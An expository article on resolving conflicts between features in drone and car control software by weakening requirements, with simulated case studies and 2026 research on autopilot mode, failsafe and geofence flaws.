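Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ describe how each requirement changes, $a$ is now a sequence of commands, and each $\Delta$ is the margin under the weaker requirement minus the margin under the original. The solution must follow the model of the surroundings, and the predicted path must meet both weaker requirements. The team translates the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some of the unknowns are whole numbers and every relation is linear, and solves it with Gurobi, a commercial solver. Requirements that aren't linear in the measured quantities don't fit this form.

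With 7 m between the boundary and the other drone, the two 5 m requirements must be relaxed by a total of slightly more than 3 m. The whole reduction can be applied to either requirement or split between them. The formula doesn't rank these solutions because they all have the same total, so the choice depends on the user's limits. If the distance to the other drone must never fall below 5 m, the distance to the boundary has to drop to just under 2 m.

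The arbiter can also weaken a requirement by changing its timing. In an example from the paper, a drone must stay above 5 m for two seconds, and its altitude at successive seconds is 6, 3 and 5.5 m. The margin is −2. If the requirement covers only the first moment, the margin becomes 1, and the amount of weakening is 3. The drone still drops to 3 m, but the requirement no longer covers that moment. Engineers should probably be more careful with this option than with a lower altitude limit, which still applies the whole time.

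### Organ delivery and surveillance

The team built the arbiter into PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones, and tested it in PX4's simulator. They used two case studies:

| Case | Feature | Original requirement | Weakest acceptable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ delivery | Delivery planner | Fly fast enough to arrive on time | The same |
| Organ delivery | Safe landing | Start landing when the battery is below 40% | Below 20% |
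| Surveillance | Runaway enforcer | Stay more than 10 units from a pursuing drone | 2 units |
| Surveillance | Boundary enforcer | When within 20 units of the boundary, move back beyond 20 | Back beyond 2 |

For each case they generated 25 random scenarios, with different starting points, speeds, routes and map sizes. They ran every scenario twice with weakening and twice with a priority rule, so that each feature ranked first in one run of each pair. The two runs with weakening differed in which feature's command the drone followed if the solver found no answer.

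Weakening scored better overall in both cases. The score averages the scaled margins of the two original requirements for as long as the conflict lasts. In the delivery case it was negative for both methods, because a drone can't land and keep flying at the same time, but it was less negative for weakening. The priority rule did best for whichever feature it put first and much worse for the other. The comparison somewhat favors weakening, since that method is designed to preserve the same kind of margin that the researchers used to score it.

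The team had also expected weakening to better guarantee that the drone would meet the minimum requirements, but the results didn't support this. The landing feature always met its minimum version under weakening but not under the priority rule. However, neither method could guarantee on-time delivery, and in some surveillance scenarios the drone was already in a position from which it could not avoid the boundary, so the solver had no answer. The worst margin for the boundary was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 with the priority rule. If distances beyond the boundary count as negative, the drone was about 2 units outside in the first case and 26 in the second.

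Chu and colleagues conclude that a priority rule may be the better choice for a function such as emergency braking, where even a small loss of performance is unacceptable. Their method is most useful when two requirements matter about equally and both can be relaxed slightly. Avoiding a boundary and avoiding another drone may well be two such requirements, but only until the distances get close to zero.

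### Wrong models and missing requirements

All three methods depend on predictions. In Chu and colleagues' model, the pursuing drone flies straight at the other one at a fixed speed. In the narrow passage, if the pursuer flew at 5 m/s instead of the assumed 3 m/s, the chosen speed of 1.5 m/s would leave a gap of 4.5 m after one second instead of the 6.5 m the arbiter predicted. Raghavan and colleagues' cars get their neighbors' speeds by radio, which works only if the neighbors have a suitable transmitter. Both papers suggest probabilistic models, since a driver or a drone may do several different things next.

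Frequent updates correct many prediction errors, but a sensor that is always wrong in the same direction produces the same error at every update. On the Lion Air flight, an arbiter that tried to keep the angle of attack low would have chosen nose-down trim repeatedly.

The arbiter also does not account for anything that the requirement leaves out. In the example with the two cars, the arbiter chooses the limiter's command because the time to collision rises to 4.59 seconds, even though the gap between the cars shrinks from 12 m to about 4.5 m at more than 50 km/h. Time to collision depends on the difference in speed, so it predicts no collision for two cars driving one meter apart at the same speed. An engineer would have to add a minimum gap to the requirement.

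Similarly, the simulated car escaped the one behind it by exceeding the speed limit, since the requirement covered only collisions. Most people would accept that in an emergency, but they might not if the car did it whenever someone followed too closely.

### Deadlines

A priority rule takes almost no time to apply, but an optimization can take too long to finish before the next command is due. Weakening took about 0.28 seconds on average, and PX4 updated its commands every 0.5 seconds in these tests, so the arbiter usually finished in time. The researchers noticed no disruption. However, they used a six-core computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, which is more than many drones carry. The average also doesn't show how often a difficult case takes more than half a second, during which a drone flying at 10 m/s travels 5 m.

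The deadline can also affect which solution the software finds, so a faster computer might give different advice in the same situation. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), which deals with conflicts between aircraft's planned paths rather than between features, limits each optimization to one second. The software tries the least disruptive change first. In one case it found no workable change of speed or altitude within the limit, so it advised the aircraft to fly a longer, S-shaped path. That process took 2.6 seconds, including the communication delay. In another case it diverted an aircraft because it had found nothing milder in time.

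An arbiter with a deadline therefore needs a fallback command. Chu and colleagues use one of the two features' commands when the solver reports that there is no solution, which brings back the priority rule in the most difficult situations.

### Who may relax a safety requirement

The user decides how far each requirement can be relaxed. In the delivery case, the researchers let the battery threshold fall from 40 to 20 percent but did not allow the delivery to be late. This favors the patient waiting for the organ, but it increases the risk that the drone will run out of power and endanger people below the flight path, who have no say in the threshold.

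A fixed ranking involves the same kind of decision, usually a cruder one. Weakening at least produces numbers that a regulator can read and object to. But the formula adds the two amounts of weakening without scaling them, and a percentage point of battery charge has no natural equivalent in meters per second. If both requirements in the delivery case could change, measuring speed in km/h instead of m/s could affect which one is weakened. The case studies avoid this problem because only the battery threshold can change in one, and both requirements concern distances in the other. A designer with more varied requirements would have to specify how much of one is worth how much of another.

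Pilots and air traffic controllers already make such trade-offs, and they can explain their reasons afterward. An arbiter would need to record which requirement it weakened, by how much, and based on what prediction, so that an investigator could explain the decision.

### Later work on weakening and on AI controllers

Chu and colleagues suggested that weakening requirements could also help a machine cope with damage or bad conditions when no features conflict. Their follow-up, *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024), develops this idea and adds recovery. In 2026, *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* applied degradation to GR(1), a restricted logic from which software can build a controller automatically.

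*Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (2026) finds the strictest timing requirement that a machine can still meet after losing some of its abilities. A model checker looks for a run that breaks the requirement. The tool then relaxes the time limits just enough to allow that run, and the process repeats until no run breaks the requirement. Juarez Dominguez's search for conflicts in cars used a similar loop, which set aside each known conflict before looking for the next. The new method guarantees that no stricter time limits would hold. An engineer could therefore use it to find out which time limits a damaged drone can still meet, but it doesn't choose between two features.

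The problem has returned to telecommunications with controllers that use AI. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) proposes a layer to supervise these controllers, which can conflict in the same way as features. The layer can settle a conflict itself, or it can notify the controllers and give them a limited time to adjust their decisions. This negotiation suits slower control loops, which have time for several rounds of messages. The choice depends on the severity of the conflict, the priority of the decisions, the circumstances and the time available.

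Griffeth and Velthuijsen proposed a similar approach for telephone features in 1994. The 2026 paper describes its framework as a first step and leaves the exact priority rules, the means of reversing a decision and tests under realistic conditions to later research.

### Modes, failsafes and geofences

The run-time methods assume that the drone will carry out the arbiter's command. Two studies from 2026 show that existing drone software may not do so. An autopilot is always in some *flight mode*, such as takeoff, hold, mission or return home, which determines whose commands it follows. A *failsafe* changes the mode automatically after a fault such as a low battery or a lost radio link. A *geofence* is a software boundary that keeps the drone inside a permitted area or outside a forbidden one. Each of these can work alone but fail when combined with the others.

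Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, used language models to look for logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, another widely used open-source autopilot. One program analyzed the code and listed 428 possible flaws. The team set aside 235 that needed hardware the simulator lacked. Other programs wrote and ran tests for the remaining 193 and checked the flight logs, which left 147. Two experts reviewed these by hand and confirmed 105 separate, previously unreported flaws.

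More than half of them, 57, concerned the handling of inputs, such as accepting a geofence with a negative radius, and 11 were departures from the protocol that drones use to communicate. Most of these are ordinary programming errors. The other 37 are closer to feature interaction. In 29, parts of the software held inconsistent information about the flight, and in 8, a safeguard failed to apply when it should have. The paper describes several PX4 cases:

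- An operator adds a no-fly zone while a mission is under way. The autopilot accepts the zone but doesn't reliably check the existing route against it, so the drone may fly in.
- An operator pauses a mission. One part of the software records the pause, but another keeps the old destination, and the drone flies on while its displayed mode says that it is holding.
- An operator moves the drone's home position into a no-fly zone. When the drone later returns home, it enters the zone.
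- A drone in a narrow corridor between two no-fly zones drifts into one of them. The recovery software pushes it out and into the other, then back again, until somebody takes over.

In the fourth case, two instances of the geofence feature conflict with each other, as instances of the same telephone feature sometimes did. An arbiter that compares simultaneous commands would not detect this conflict in the corridor, because the two recovery commands come one after the other. An arbiter with a long enough lookahead and a requirement that covered both zones might find a way out along the corridor.

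In the first three cases, the features conflict because they use different or outdated information. An arbiter placed just before the motors would receive no competing commands, only a single ordinary command to fly to the next point.

### Human takeover in simulation and in the field

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues tested Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system that runs on top of PX4. The mission software and the autopilot each have their own modes and failsafes, and a human pilot can intervene by radio. These layers can depend on one another in subtle ways. For example, developers might set the mission software to react after 20 seconds without a signal and the autopilot after 60, so that the mission software can try to recover first.

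The team's tool, SaFUZZ, flew simulated missions and injected mode changes at different moments. Some tests added wind, poor satellite reception or a geofence. In 248 hours it ran 11,160 tests, of which 77 failed. The failures fell into 11 kinds. Three of these kinds were false alarms caused by a gap in the tool's rules, one was a fault in the autopilot, and the other seven involved changes of mode or state.

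One of the seven prevented a pilot from taking control during takeoff. The pilot's request failed in all 20 simulated runs when it came within the first second, in 65 percent of runs when it came between one and five seconds, and in none after that. The drone switched modes during each takeoff and responded reliably to the pilot only after the switch. The developers hadn't known this, and a test that always requested control at ten seconds would have missed the failure.

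In another failure, the drone ignored an order to return home that it received during takeoff, because the requirements didn't specify what it should do in that case. The team decided that it should land.

Drone Response's developers had found only one of the eight genuine faults during 18 months of normal work, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. They had automated tests, but routine testing can easily miss rare combinations of mode and timing.

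Chambers and colleagues then tried to reproduce six of the faults with a real six-rotor drone. Four occurred again, including the ignored takeover. In one, the drone switched back and forth between landing and following its mission, with an outdated destination still in memory, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. In the other two, which both involved geofences, the real drone obeyed the pilot, unlike the simulated one. The real geofences were unreliable in a different way, often triggering earlier than expected. These differences between simulated and real drones also matter for the run-time arbiters, because Raghavan and colleagues and Chu and colleagues tested theirs only in simulators, and one of the features in the surveillance case enforces a boundary.
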